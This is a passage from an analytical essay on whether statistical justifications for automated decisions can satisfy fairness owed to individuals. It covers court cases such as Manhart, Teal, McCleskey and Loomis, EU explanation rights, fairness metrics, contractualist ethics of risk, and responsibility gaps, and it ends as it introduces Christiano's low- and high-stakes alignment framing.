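Burger was right that the Department couldn't predict individual deaths, but that doesn't explain why it should sort people by sex. Smoking and marriage also predict lifespan, and so did race. Stevens pointed out that a white baby born in 1973 could expect to live 6.3 years longer than a nonwhite one, but that the law clearly wouldn't let an employer set pay by race. *Manhart* therefore adds a legal constraint to the reference class problem, since the law may forbid an employer to use a class even when it predicts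 accurately. A modern system that set contributions using hundreds of variables would face the same objection if sex were one of them.

Although the women won, the Court refused to order refunds of past contributions, partly because the cost could have fallen on other employees and pensioners. It also left employers free to set aside equal sums and let retirees buy pensions on the open market, where insurers could still take sex into account.

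### A fair total and an unfair test

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the employer had good results for the same group that was complaining. Winnie Teal and three other black employees had worked as provisional supervisors in a Connecticut welfare agency for almost two years. They had to pass a written test to keep the job, and all four failed. They sued, arguing that the test disproportionately excluded black candidates and was unrelated to the job.

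About a month before the trial, the state promoted some of those who had passed. It considered their past work and their supervisors' recommendations, and took steps to ensure that a significant number of the new supervisors came from minorities.

| | Black candidates | White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) |
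| Share of those who passed who won promotion | 42% | 17% |

Connecticut argued that there was no discrimination because black candidates had ended up doing better than white ones. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by five votes to four. Justice William Brennan wrote that Title VII protects each employee's opportunity to compete, and that favourable treatment of other black employees didn't excuse a discriminatory barrier that these four faced.

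The last row of the table shows why the defence was weak. The state made up for the test's effect at the second stage, but only for people who had passed the test. If black candidates had passed at the white rate, about 12 more of them would have reached that stage, and the 11 promotions given to other people did not help those 12. But the ruling didn't entitle Teal to a promotion, because the state could still try to prove that the test measured skills a supervisor needs.

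Justice Lewis Powell reasonably argued in dissent that if an employee relied on one set of group figures, the employer must be allowed to reply with another. Teal's claim was one of *disparate impact*, meaning that a rule that looks neutral disproportionately harms a group. A claimant proves this with group figures and does not need to show that anyone meant to discriminate. Powell also warned that employers might abandon tests and adopt quotas, which would be unfair to individuals of every race.

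Powell added that the ruling would be easy to avoid. An employer could combine the test with everything else in a single decision and then promote far fewer black candidates than Connecticut had, without being liable for disparate impact. That is a weakness in the majority's rule, but a single decision would at least have let Teal's two years in the job be weighed against her test score. *The Bottom Line Limitation to the Rule of Griggs v. Duke Power*, a law review article, defends the majority and would extend its ruling to situations where most observers assumed the bottom line still counted.

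Federal enforcement agencies already had a sensible compromise. They normally took no action against an employer whose overall results were fair, but they stated that a rejected individual could still complain and go to court. A regulator with limited staff has good reason to look at overall results first. An employer that uses AI to reject half its applicants before anyone reads their applications is in much the same position as Connecticut, and fair overall results wouldn't necessarily protect it from a claim by someone the AI rejected.

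### Race and one death sentence

In 1978 a Georgia jury convicted Warren McCleskey, a black man, of murdering a white police officer during a robbery, and recommended the death penalty. McCleskey later challenged the sentence with a study of more than 2,000 Georgia murder cases by David Baldus and two colleagues. *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on his challenge, summarizes the study's findings. Courts had imposed the death penalty in 22% of cases with a black defendant and a white victim, but in 1% of those with a black defendant and a black victim. After the researchers took account of 39 non-racial factors, defendants whose victims were white were 4.3 times as likely to receive a death sentence as those whose victims were black.

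The Court assumed that the study was statistically valid but still ruled against McCleskey, five to four. Powell, now writing for the majority, held that McCleskey had to prove that the people who decided his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose. McCleskey had no evidence about those people, only naked statistical evidence. His own expert had testified that the models described averages, and that race's role in a given case "cannot be determined from statistics".

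Powell had to explain why courts accepted statistics as proof of intentional discrimination in jury lists and employment. He argued that an employer makes many decisions based on a few criteria, so an unexplained pattern suggests a policy, and a court can ask the employer to explain it. Baldus, by contrast, had combined the decisions of hundreds of different juries, each weighing countless facts, and courts don't make jurors testify about their reasons. The New Georgia Encyclopedia's *McCleskey v. Kemp* quotes Powell's conclusion: "we decline to assume that what is unexplained is invidious."

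Brennan's dissent used the figures for the cases most like McCleskey's, in which the crime was serious but the jury had a real choice about the sentence. Juries imposed death in 34% of these cases when the victim was white and 14% when the victim was black. So 20 of every 34 defendants sentenced to death in the white-victim cases, or 59%, would not have received that sentence if the victim had been black. The excess share in a claim about a harmful drug is calculated the same way. McCleskey's relative risk of about 2.4 would have passed the doubling test that the families in the Bendectin case failed.

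The 59% figure supports a claim that the victim's race made a difference, but it can't show that anyone intended it to. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection required McCleskey to prove intent. Brennan relied instead on the ban on cruel and unusual punishment, and argued that in earlier cases the Court had asked only whether a sentencing system created too great a *risk* of arbitrary death sentences. On that view, McCleskey's claim was about the system, so a study of 2,000 cases was the right evidence for it. The majority feared that accepting the argument would open every kind of sentence to challenge, even over disparities linked to a defendant's sex or looks.

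Brennan had the better argument, at least about the death penalty. If a study can never prove what happened in one case, and the courts won't let anyone question the jurors, a defendant has almost no way to prove bias that nobody admits. Georgia executed McCleskey in 1991. Powell later told his biographer that he would change his vote. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *35 Years After McCleskey v. Kemp*, the law professor Alexis Hoag has used three decades of newer data to argue for another constitutional challenge. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets defendants use statistical evidence of racial disparities without proving intent.

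Powell's reasons for distrusting the study would be much weaker if an AI system had made the decisions. One model applied to 100,000 applicants is more like a single employer than hundreds of juries, and its developer can test it and explain the results.

### A risk score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender's history with group data and scores the risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned these scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

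Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and on his own case. The company that made COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he couldn't check how COMPAS had scored him. The company wrote in its guide that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a poor record under supervision could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having been violent.

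In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted future use of the scores. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it can't be the determining factor. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that include a score must also carry warnings, including one that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.

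These uses are less distinct than they sound. If a judge decides that somebody can't live safely in the community, the alternative is normally prison. The warnings also advise judges to be careful without specifying how much weight a score deserves. It would help judges to know, for example, the chance that a random person who reoffends has a higher score than a random person who doesn't. A 2010 validation study in California estimated this chance at about 70% for general reoffending, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

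The judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it little or no weight. This made the sentence easier to uphold but left open what should happen when a score changes the sentence.

The court also allowed COMPAS to take sex into account because doing so made the scores more accurate. Los Angeles had defended its pension plan with a very similar argument and lost. The legal claims were different, since Title VII covers employment, and Loomis argued that the score denied him due process, not equal protection. Still, it is odd that the law permits the use of a true generalisation about men and women in prison sentencing when it forbids this in setting pension deductions.

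### Who can rely on the group

| Case | Who relied on group figures | To show what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manhart* | The employer | That each woman should pay more | Rejected |
| *Teal* | The employees | That the test excluded black candidates | Accepted, though the state could still justify the test |
| *Teal* | The employer | That the promotions were fair overall | Rejected as a defence |
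| *McCleskey* | The defendant | That race had affected his sentence | Rejected |
| *Loomis* | The state | That he was likely to reoffend | Allowed, with limits |

Statistics were not enough for the institution in the two employment cases or for the individual in *McCleskey*. Powell and Brennan each had a consistent position, although they seem to have switched sides between *Teal* and *McCleskey*. Powell wanted the overall result to count in *Teal* and rejected a statistical study in *McCleskey*, while Brennan did the reverse. Powell thought that group figures could answer a claim about a group but couldn't prove what one jury intended. Brennan thought that the law protected each person from an unfair test or an unacceptable risk of bias, and that group figures could be evidence of such a problem but couldn't excuse it.

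Brennan's approach is more useful for AI. A statistic can be good evidence that a rule is unfair to everyone who faces it. But if the law gives each person a right to fair treatment, an institution can't satisfy that right by treating other people well.

*McCleskey* and *Loomis* are the hardest cases to reconcile, and in both the state benefited from the doubt. The study McCleskey relied on accounted for many other explanations, but it couldn't help him because it didn't prove anything about his own jury. Loomis's score came from a secret method that nobody had yet validated for Wisconsin, and the judge could consider it even though it couldn't show that Loomis in particular was high-risk.

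Part of the difference is justified. McCleskey offered statistics as his only proof, while the judge in Loomis's case had other reasons for the sentence. McCleskey was also trying to prove a past fact, but Loomis's judge had to make a prediction, and every prediction about a person depends on what similar people have done. A judge who relies on experience instead of a score also generalises, though less openly. None of this justifies accepting a secret method, since Loomis could have challenged a published one more effectively.

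### The right to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

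The EU's Court of Justice ruled on one customer's complaint in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused the customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found them not creditworthy enough. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

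For the woman the bank refused, such an explanation might be that an unpaid phone bill on her file lowered her score by 30 points, and that she would have got the loan without it. She could reply that the bill was her former flatmate's. Telling her that the system is right about 94% of applicants wouldn't satisfy the requirement, because she still wouldn't know how the bank used her data or have anything to contest. American credit law similarly requires a lender to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and telling the applicant that her score was too low isn't enough.

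One weakness of explanations of this kind is that several can be true at once. Perhaps the woman would have got the loan if she had earned €200 more a month, and would also have got it if she had lived in a different district. A bank that would rather not discuss districts could tell her only about her income. That explanation would be accurate, but it would hide what might be her best ground for complaint.

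The Court of Justice also gave trade secrets less protection than the Wisconsin court did. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. National law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved. The GDPR mostly doesn't govern criminal sentencing, so this ruling wouldn't have decided Loomis's case even in Europe, but a court could have used the same procedure to test his score without making the method public.

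Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. In 2023 the Court of Justice partly closed this gap by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even if a person makes the final choice. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from many kinds of high-risk systems, including ones used for hiring, credit and public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

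The AI Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Although Article 86 is in a separate chapter, it depends on the postponed rules' definition of a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it before that date. An accuracy figure alone wouldn't satisfy Article 86, because it doesn't describe the system's role in a particular decision or the decision's main elements.

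An explanation doesn't prove that a decision was right. A bank could explain every refusal perfectly while using a system that wrongly refused half the people it turned down. Regulators therefore still need the error rates, even though the refused applicant needs something else. (How well anyone can explain the output of a complex model is a separate, technical question.)

### Fair to groups and fair to individuals

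Computer scientists have tried to build fairness into the system itself, mostly with measures that compare groups. *Statistical parity* requires a system to approve the same share of each group, while other measures require its errors to be equally common in each. Fairness measures can conflict, as they did with COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court cited a 2016 analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida, which found that COMPAS was far more likely to wrongly rate defendants as higher risk if they were black than if they were white. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis and argued that a given score meant much the same risk of reoffending for both groups.

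Both can be true. Suppose a program flags people as high risk in two groups with different rates of reoffending:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Go on to reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but don't reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% |
| Share of those who don't reoffend who get a flag | 20% | 5% |

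A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the program catches 60% of reoffenders in each. But among people who won't reoffend, the program is four times as likely to flag someone in group A as someone in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved versions of the general result that no imperfect program can equalise all these measures at once when groups reoffend at different rates.

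Even a program that equalised the two groups' error rates might do nothing for the people it had wrongly flagged. It could flag another 120 people in group B who won't reoffend, which would raise that group's rate to 20%, the same as group A's. The 100 people wrongly flagged in group A would be no better off.

Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted a guarantee for individuals. They showed that a company could satisfy statistical parity dishonestly, for example by choosing the best applicants from one group and deliberately poor ones from another. It could then use the poor results to justify discrimination later. Their alternative, *individual fairness*, is that a system should treat similar people similarly. If M(x) is the probability that the system approves person x, and d(x, y) measures how different x and y are for the purpose of the decision, then every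 pair of people must satisfy

|M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Under individual fairness, if two loan applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of approval can differ by at most 5 percentage points. This rules out a sharp cut-off that refuses everyone with 599 points and approves everyone with 600. If each point counts as a difference of 0.01, the chance of approval has to rise gradually over at least 100 points. An applicant near the middle might then have a 50% chance, so the bank would in effect toss a coin. Two identical applicants would have equal chances but could get opposite answers, and the one who was refused might not feel that the bank had treated her fairly.

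A more basic objection is that somebody has to decide who counts as similar. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a suitable measure of similarity, and suggest that a regulator or civil rights organisation might set it. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2021 that choosing the measure requires moral judgements that the definition was supposed to help with, and that a measure learned from people's past judgements may copy their biases. Two loan applicants might have the same skills, except that one took three years off work to care for a child. Data can show how often people like each of them repay loans, but can't settle whether the bank should treat the time off as a difference between them.

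Both sides in *Manhart* could have accepted the principle that similar employees should make similar contributions. The Department thought a man and a woman of the same age and salary were different because the woman would probably live longer. The Court held that an employer had to treat them as the same. Neither side could have been proved right using mortality tables.

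## Whether a justified system can still wrong someone

Disputes like the one in *Manhart* turn on a moral judgement that no statistic can settle. Defenders of AI have a moral argument of their own, which the developer of the medical chatbot might put to the woman who bled after taking ibuprofen with warfarin:

1. Releasing the chatbot lowers everyone's expected harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.
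2. A policy that lowers everyone's expected harm is justified.
3. An act that follows from a justified policy is justified.
4. So nobody harmed by such an act was wronged.

The argument is appealing because it doesn't rely on benefits to other people to justify the risk to the person harmed. If the policy was in her interest when the developer adopted it, it's hard to see what she can object to. But a good overall record doesn't even show that the policy lowered each person's expected harm.

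### Whose risk falls

Suppose a million people have a question about combining medicines. Without the chatbot, most of them would guess and the rest would ask a pharmacist:

| What people would otherwise do | People | Harmed without the chatbot | Harmed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 800,000 | 80 | 16 |
| Ask a pharmacist | 200,000 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 81 | 20 |

The chatbot prevents three quarters of the harm, but it makes people who would otherwise have asked a pharmacist four times as likely to be hurt. Some of them may have knowingly accepted a little more risk to get an answer at midnight. Others may use the chatbot because their local pharmacy lost its customers and closed, and they never agreed to the added risk.

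Some people bear a risk and get nothing in return. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path and loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Ten million people are in Jeb's position, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten will be hurt. A pedestrian who never uses driverless taxis is like Jeb if the taxis add traffic to her street, but she benefits if they replace worse drivers.

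The risk may also have risen for a group the developer hasn't looked at, such as users who only hint that they are in crisis. Whether the policy is justified depends heavily on how much the developer knows about each person.

### Prospects beforehand or complaints afterwards

A utilitarian, who judges policies by their total harms and benefits, would approve of the chatbot because 20 is less than 81. Many people reject this method because it would allow enough mild headaches to outweigh a death. The best-known alternative is *contractualism*, developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. On this view, an act is right if it can be justified to each person under principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so many people's headaches cannot be added together to outweigh one person's death.

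Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will be hurt. *Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before the outcome is known, while *ex post* contractualists compare the complaints people will have once some of them have been hurt.

The philosopher Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in 2015 with a case that Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes in detail. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of three vaccines:

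| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, each with one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name die | Certain death | Death |

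An ex ante contractualist would choose vaccine 2, and an ex post contractualist would choose vaccine 1. Frick argues for vaccine 2 by considering one child at a time. Suppose full health is worth 10 to a girl called Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 9.99 and vaccine 1 gives her 8, so anybody who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Afterwards, the government could truthfully tell each bereaved family that it had done what was best for their child, given what anyone knew, and the chatbot's developer would like to say the same to the woman.

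Rüger thinks contractualists should reject this argument, though he finds it seductive. He imagines a villain who has shut 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where flying debris will leave each hostage with a permanent but fairly minor disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would have you save her, because she has far more to lose than anyone else.

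Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. If life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5, the expected value for each hostage is

- 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box
- 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52 if he shoots at the others.

An ex ante contractualist therefore has to let one hostage die to spare the others a much smaller harm. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque. Frick's supporters can reply that every hostage would have voted for this choice, which Rüger accepts. That is a good reply, but the justification still depends on nobody knowing who is in danger.

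Unlike the hostages, a developer can often do something about its ignorance. Frick discusses a version of the vaccine case in which an expensive test could identify the children who will die. He thinks the government may vaccinate without running the test, because there are justifiable limits on what it must spend to find out. By the same reasoning, a developer can't defend itself by citing the 0.1% rate for all users if it could cheaply have discovered that users in crisis get a dangerous reply in 9% of conversations. If it knew about the 9% rate, those users were more like the children whom doctors could name.

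Rescue cases are also a problem for the ex ante view. In another of Frick's examples, a trapped miner, Jones, will die without help. The money for his rescue could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1% each, which would save two lives on average. An ex ante contractualist would rescue Jones, because his certain death outweighs any one miner's two-point reduction in risk. But if there were 1,000 other miners, the same reduction in risk would save 20 lives on average, and Frick admits that saving Jones would then go too far. He would appeal to a separate principle about avoiding a much greater loss of life.

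An ex post contractualist could still rescue Jones with only 100 other miners, even though the two expected deaths among them outnumber his. Rüger points out that two is only an average and that the chance of at least two deaths is about 60%, which the contractualist could take into account. Zameska discusses a stricter principle, on which two cases deserve the same treatment if the expected loss is the same, however it is spread across possible outcomes. One objection is that Jones is a real person with a complaint, while the future victims may never exist.

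A more serious problem for the ex post view is that it seems to forbid too much. If it is nearly certain that debris will kill somebody like Jeb, that person's complaint outweighs any traveller's interest in flying. Endörfer accepts that air travel should then stop, absent some special justification, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people's homes. Most people will find this too demanding. He adds that the ex post view is more permissive when there are deaths on both sides. If letting ambulances break traffic rules kills one person but saves two, each person's complaint is equally strong, and saving more people can justify the policy.

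This makes the developer's second claim quite strong for some systems and weak for others. Automated cars that prevent far more deaths than they cause should satisfy both kinds of contractualist, at least if they don't shift the danger onto a particular group. A companion chatbot that gives millions of people mild enjoyment but contributes to a few suicides is much harder to defend. An ex ante contractualist might accept it if the risk to each user was tiny, but an ex post contractualist would not.

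### Justifying a practice and justifying an act

The developer may have been right to release the chatbot even if some of its answers were unjustified. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes between justifying a practice and justifying an act within it. In his example, a boy asks his father why J is in jail, and the father says that J robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father might say that it protects good people from bad ones. A legislator can defend the practice of punishment by its future benefits, but a judge has to defend J's sentence by what J did.

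Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarians against the charge that they would hang an innocent man to stop a crime wave. He imagined an institution with the power to do this and called it "telishment". Its officials could secretly frame innocent people whenever they thought it would benefit society. Nobody could check the officials' decisions, and citizens would never know whether a convict was guilty or whether they might be framed next. A utilitarian who considered the whole institution would almost certainly reject it.

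Promises work in a similar way. The practice of promising is useful because it stops people from reconsidering each promise on its merits. A man who breaks a promise and says only that doing so was best on the whole has misunderstood what a promise is. Rawls compares him to a batter who asks for a fourth strike because he thinks that would be best on this occasion.

The chatbot's developer makes the same mistake if it defends the ibuprofen answer by citing how many people the chatbot helps. Those benefits are a reason to have a medical chatbot, but the answer still has to meet the standards of medical advice. It doesn't, because it fails to take account of the drugs the patient mentioned.

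The developer could reply that the practice in question is releasing a well-tested system that everyone knows will sometimes fail, rather than giving advice. A vaccine causes a severe allergic reaction in a few patients, and a nurse who gives it correctly does nothing wrong even when this happens. The comparison has some force, because the developer may have been as careful as the nurse. But the nurse's injection was what good practice required and the chatbot's answer was not, so the developer has defended the decision to release the chatbot but not the answer it gave.

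The decision to release the chatbot also included many smaller choices. The developer writes the chatbot's rules and can change them at any time, unlike a batter, who can't change the rules of baseball during a game. In Rawls's terms, the developer is both legislator and judge. Somebody either decided that a question mentioning warfarin would get no more checking than one about a sore throat, or never considered it. The woman can object to that without claiming that the chatbot should never have existed.

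Rawls's method also works against the developer's whole argument. If a public rule excused every harmful output from any system with a good enough record, developers would investigate fewer complaints, and the record would become less reliable. Even someone who cares only about overall benefit therefore has good reason to want individual failures examined.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the third claim, because a justified act can still leave someone owed something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker, caught in a blizzard, who breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. The hiker does the right thing, but most people think he should pay for the furniture. Philosophers disagree about whether he wronged the owner, but the owner clearly has more grounds for complaint than if lightning had burned the cabin down.

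### Who answers for an act nobody chose

The hiker knew he was burning somebody's furniture, but nobody at the developer chose to tell the woman that ibuprofen was fine. Some philosophers think this leaves nobody to hold responsible.

Matthias (2004) gave this problem its usual name in *The responsibility gap*. He argues that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The operating manual normally determines who has control of a machine. The operator is responsible for what the machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

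A machine that keeps learning after its sale upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents who switched the robot on couldn't have expected it. He doesn't think statistics help. In a footnote, he gives the example that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, and calls this "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

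Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He argues that the programmers wouldn't be, because they built the weapon to make its own choices, that the commanding officer wouldn't be, because he can't control those choices, and that it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use such weapons, since somebody must be responsible for killing in war. Matthias thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to change how it assigns responsibility. The handbook chapter *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* asks whether there is a gap in responsibility at all.

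One reason for doubt is that people made many choices before the robot hit the child. Its designers let it pick its own speed in homes with children, when they could have set a limit. A shop may have sold it for use around toddlers. If other owners had already reported galloping, somebody at the company should have read the reports. These people controlled how likely the collision was, though not the collision itself. The gap is also narrower for a chatbot that stops learning after release, because the developer can test the same model that people will use.

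Another proposal is for a person of sufficiently high standing to agree in advance to answer for whatever machines used in war do, even if that person couldn't otherwise be held responsible for it. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. Victims would then have someone to question and perhaps someone to pay them. But an innocent man doesn't become guilty by offering to serve another man's sentence, so it is unclear whether a general can become blameworthy for an atrocity by volunteering.

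Hilbert (2026) argues in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that human intentions shape every stage of building and using an AI system, and that responsibility should follow the choices people make at each stage. People choose what the model should optimise, select its training data, decide where to deploy it and with what safeguards, type the prompts, and watch for harm afterwards. The more specifically someone intended an output, or the more easily they could have foreseen that kind of output, the larger their share of responsibility. For example, if a deployer's interface cuts the model's memory of earlier messages, responsibility shifts from the developer to the deployer.

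Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Suppose that damage occurs whenever an ordinary die shows the same number five times in a row. The manufacturer chose to make a six-sided die and could have calculated that this would happen about once in every 1,300 sets of five rolls, even though it didn't choose any particular roll. Randomness therefore doesn't remove the manufacturer's responsibility, which depends on whether the design and the warnings were good enough.

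Hilbert and Matthias disagree mainly about what a person needs to control. The developer couldn't have predicted the answer this woman got, so nobody there knowingly told her that ibuprofen was fine. But if the developer had a good estimate of the failure rate, it knowingly released a system that would give dangerous advice about medicines to around 55 people. That seems enough control to make the developer answerable for all of those answers, including hers.

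Despite its title, Hilbert's account relies mostly on foresight. Knowing that a developer intended to train a helpful chatbot does little to settle who is at fault when it gives bad advice. And if the developer foresaw the risk, reduced it as far as it reasonably could, and was right to release the chatbot, we may trace every human choice and find no bad ones, so tracing those choices may not be enough to assign blame.

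### What a victim may still be owed

The woman could still ask for three different things, and the developer's good conduct doesn't affect them all in the same way.

An explanation is the easiest to justify. If a policy has to be justifiable to each person, it has to be justifiable to the woman, so the developer should be able to show her that the justification covers her case. The tests might have left out patients on warfarin, or a known fault might have caused the answer. She needs to know whether either happened before she can decide whether to blame anyone, so the duty to explain can't depend on first proving fault, whatever legal right to an explanation she may have.

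The case for compensation without fault is also strong, though it depends on whether the developer should pay people for the risk or for the injury. Endörfer compares two ways of treating the ten million people under the flight paths:

| Scheme | Each person at risk gets | Each injured person gets | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for risk | $0.50 | Nothing more | $5 million |
| Payment for injury | Nothing | $500,000 | $5 million |

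Payment for risk and payment for injury are each worth 50 cents beforehand to anyone who cares only about the average payout. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer payment for injury, and would have to choose payment for risk if it rose to $1. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, who has just lost an arm, that he has already been paid his dollar. Developers might make a similar argument without paying anyone, by saying that a free and useful chatbot already compensates its users for the small risk of bad advice.

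The obvious reply is that people buy insurance because money matters more to them after a disaster. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger payment in advance would overcome any normal aversion to risk. Ex ante contractualists could also say that everyone has a duty to help Jeb once he is hurt. But if that duty covers only the ambulance, their view is still callous. If it covers the full $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too, and they no longer have to ban air travel when money can repair the injuries.

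The two views may be better suited to different questions. People's prospects before a system is released are a reasonable guide to whether to release it, but a poor guide to how to treat someone it has already injured. An ex ante contractualist can decide to release the chatbot and still need another principle to explain why its developer should pay the woman's hospital bill.

Hilbert suggests existing models for compensating people in her position. American vaccine manufacturers pay a tax on each dose into a fund for people with vaccine injuries, and nuclear operators pool their insurance. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. He thinks such funds should complement liability for fault, not replace it, which seems right because a developer that paid a fixed tax regardless of its conduct would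 have little financial reason to fix its chatbot.

Unlike a human driver, a company expects a certain number of injuries from its automated cars, profits from the activity that causes them, and can include the cost in its prices. These differences can justify paying people whom an automated car injures blamelessly, even though a blameless human driver would owe them nothing. A government could also remove any unfairness by covering everyone, as New Zealand does for most accidental injuries.

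Compensation can't make every risk acceptable, and it can't repair a death. Endörfer considers a rule that would let people fire a gun with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, as long as they paid for any injury. Full payment wouldn't make this right, because the rule would let people use other people's bodies for a fee.

Blame requires fault. It would be appropriate if the developer had ignored an easy fix or hidden earlier complaints, but not if it had taken every reasonable precaution. An apology can admit fault, which is appropriate only if there was some, or it can express regret for having played a part in somebody's injury. A careful developer can sincerely express such regret. A company that apologises for "any inconvenience" while refusing to explain what happened neither admits fault nor expresses regret for its part in the injury.

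### Two equally careful developers

Suppose two developers run the same tests, install the same safeguards and release equally reliable chatbots. Each chatbot gives a million answers, and each answer has a one in a million chance of killing somebody. The chance that a given chatbot kills nobody is about 37%, so there is a 47% chance that exactly one of them kills anyone.

If two developers differ only in luck and only one's chatbot kills someone, people will probably judge that developer more harshly. Philosophers call this *moral luck*, a term that Bernard Williams introduced in 1976 in a debate with Thomas Nagel. Judging the developers differently conflicts with the common belief that people deserve blame only for what they can control.

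One explanation is that observers rarely know how careful a developer was, so they treat a death as a reason to suspect that it wasn't careful enough. In this example, though, we know that the developers were equally careful, so the death isn't further evidence about their conduct, and neither deserves blame. If both had skipped the same important test, both would deserve blame, including the one whose chatbot happened to kill nobody.

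Luck does affect what each developer should do next. Only one of them owes a bereaved family an explanation and perhaps compensation. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Similarly, responding to the death only by citing its excellent record would be a new failing by the developer, and one entirely within its control.

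Luck also matters less as the number of users grows. Most drivers who glance at their phones never hit anybody, so a driver who kills a child while glancing at a phone has been unlucky as well as careless. If each chatbot gave 100 million answers instead of one million, both would almost certainly cause deaths, so neither developer could blame those deaths on bad luck.

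## What alignment theory can promise about each decision

Tests and crash records describe what a system has already done. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, want good reasons to expect a system to behave well before anyone relies on it. Much of their theory still offers only guarantees about average behavior, but a few proposals address each decision separately.

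### Low stakes and high stakes

In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divided the alignment problem into low-stakes and high-stakes situations. In a *low-stakes* situation, a few decisions cannot matter much on their own, so people care only about a system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a *high-stakes* situation, a single decision can do serious and irreversible harm.

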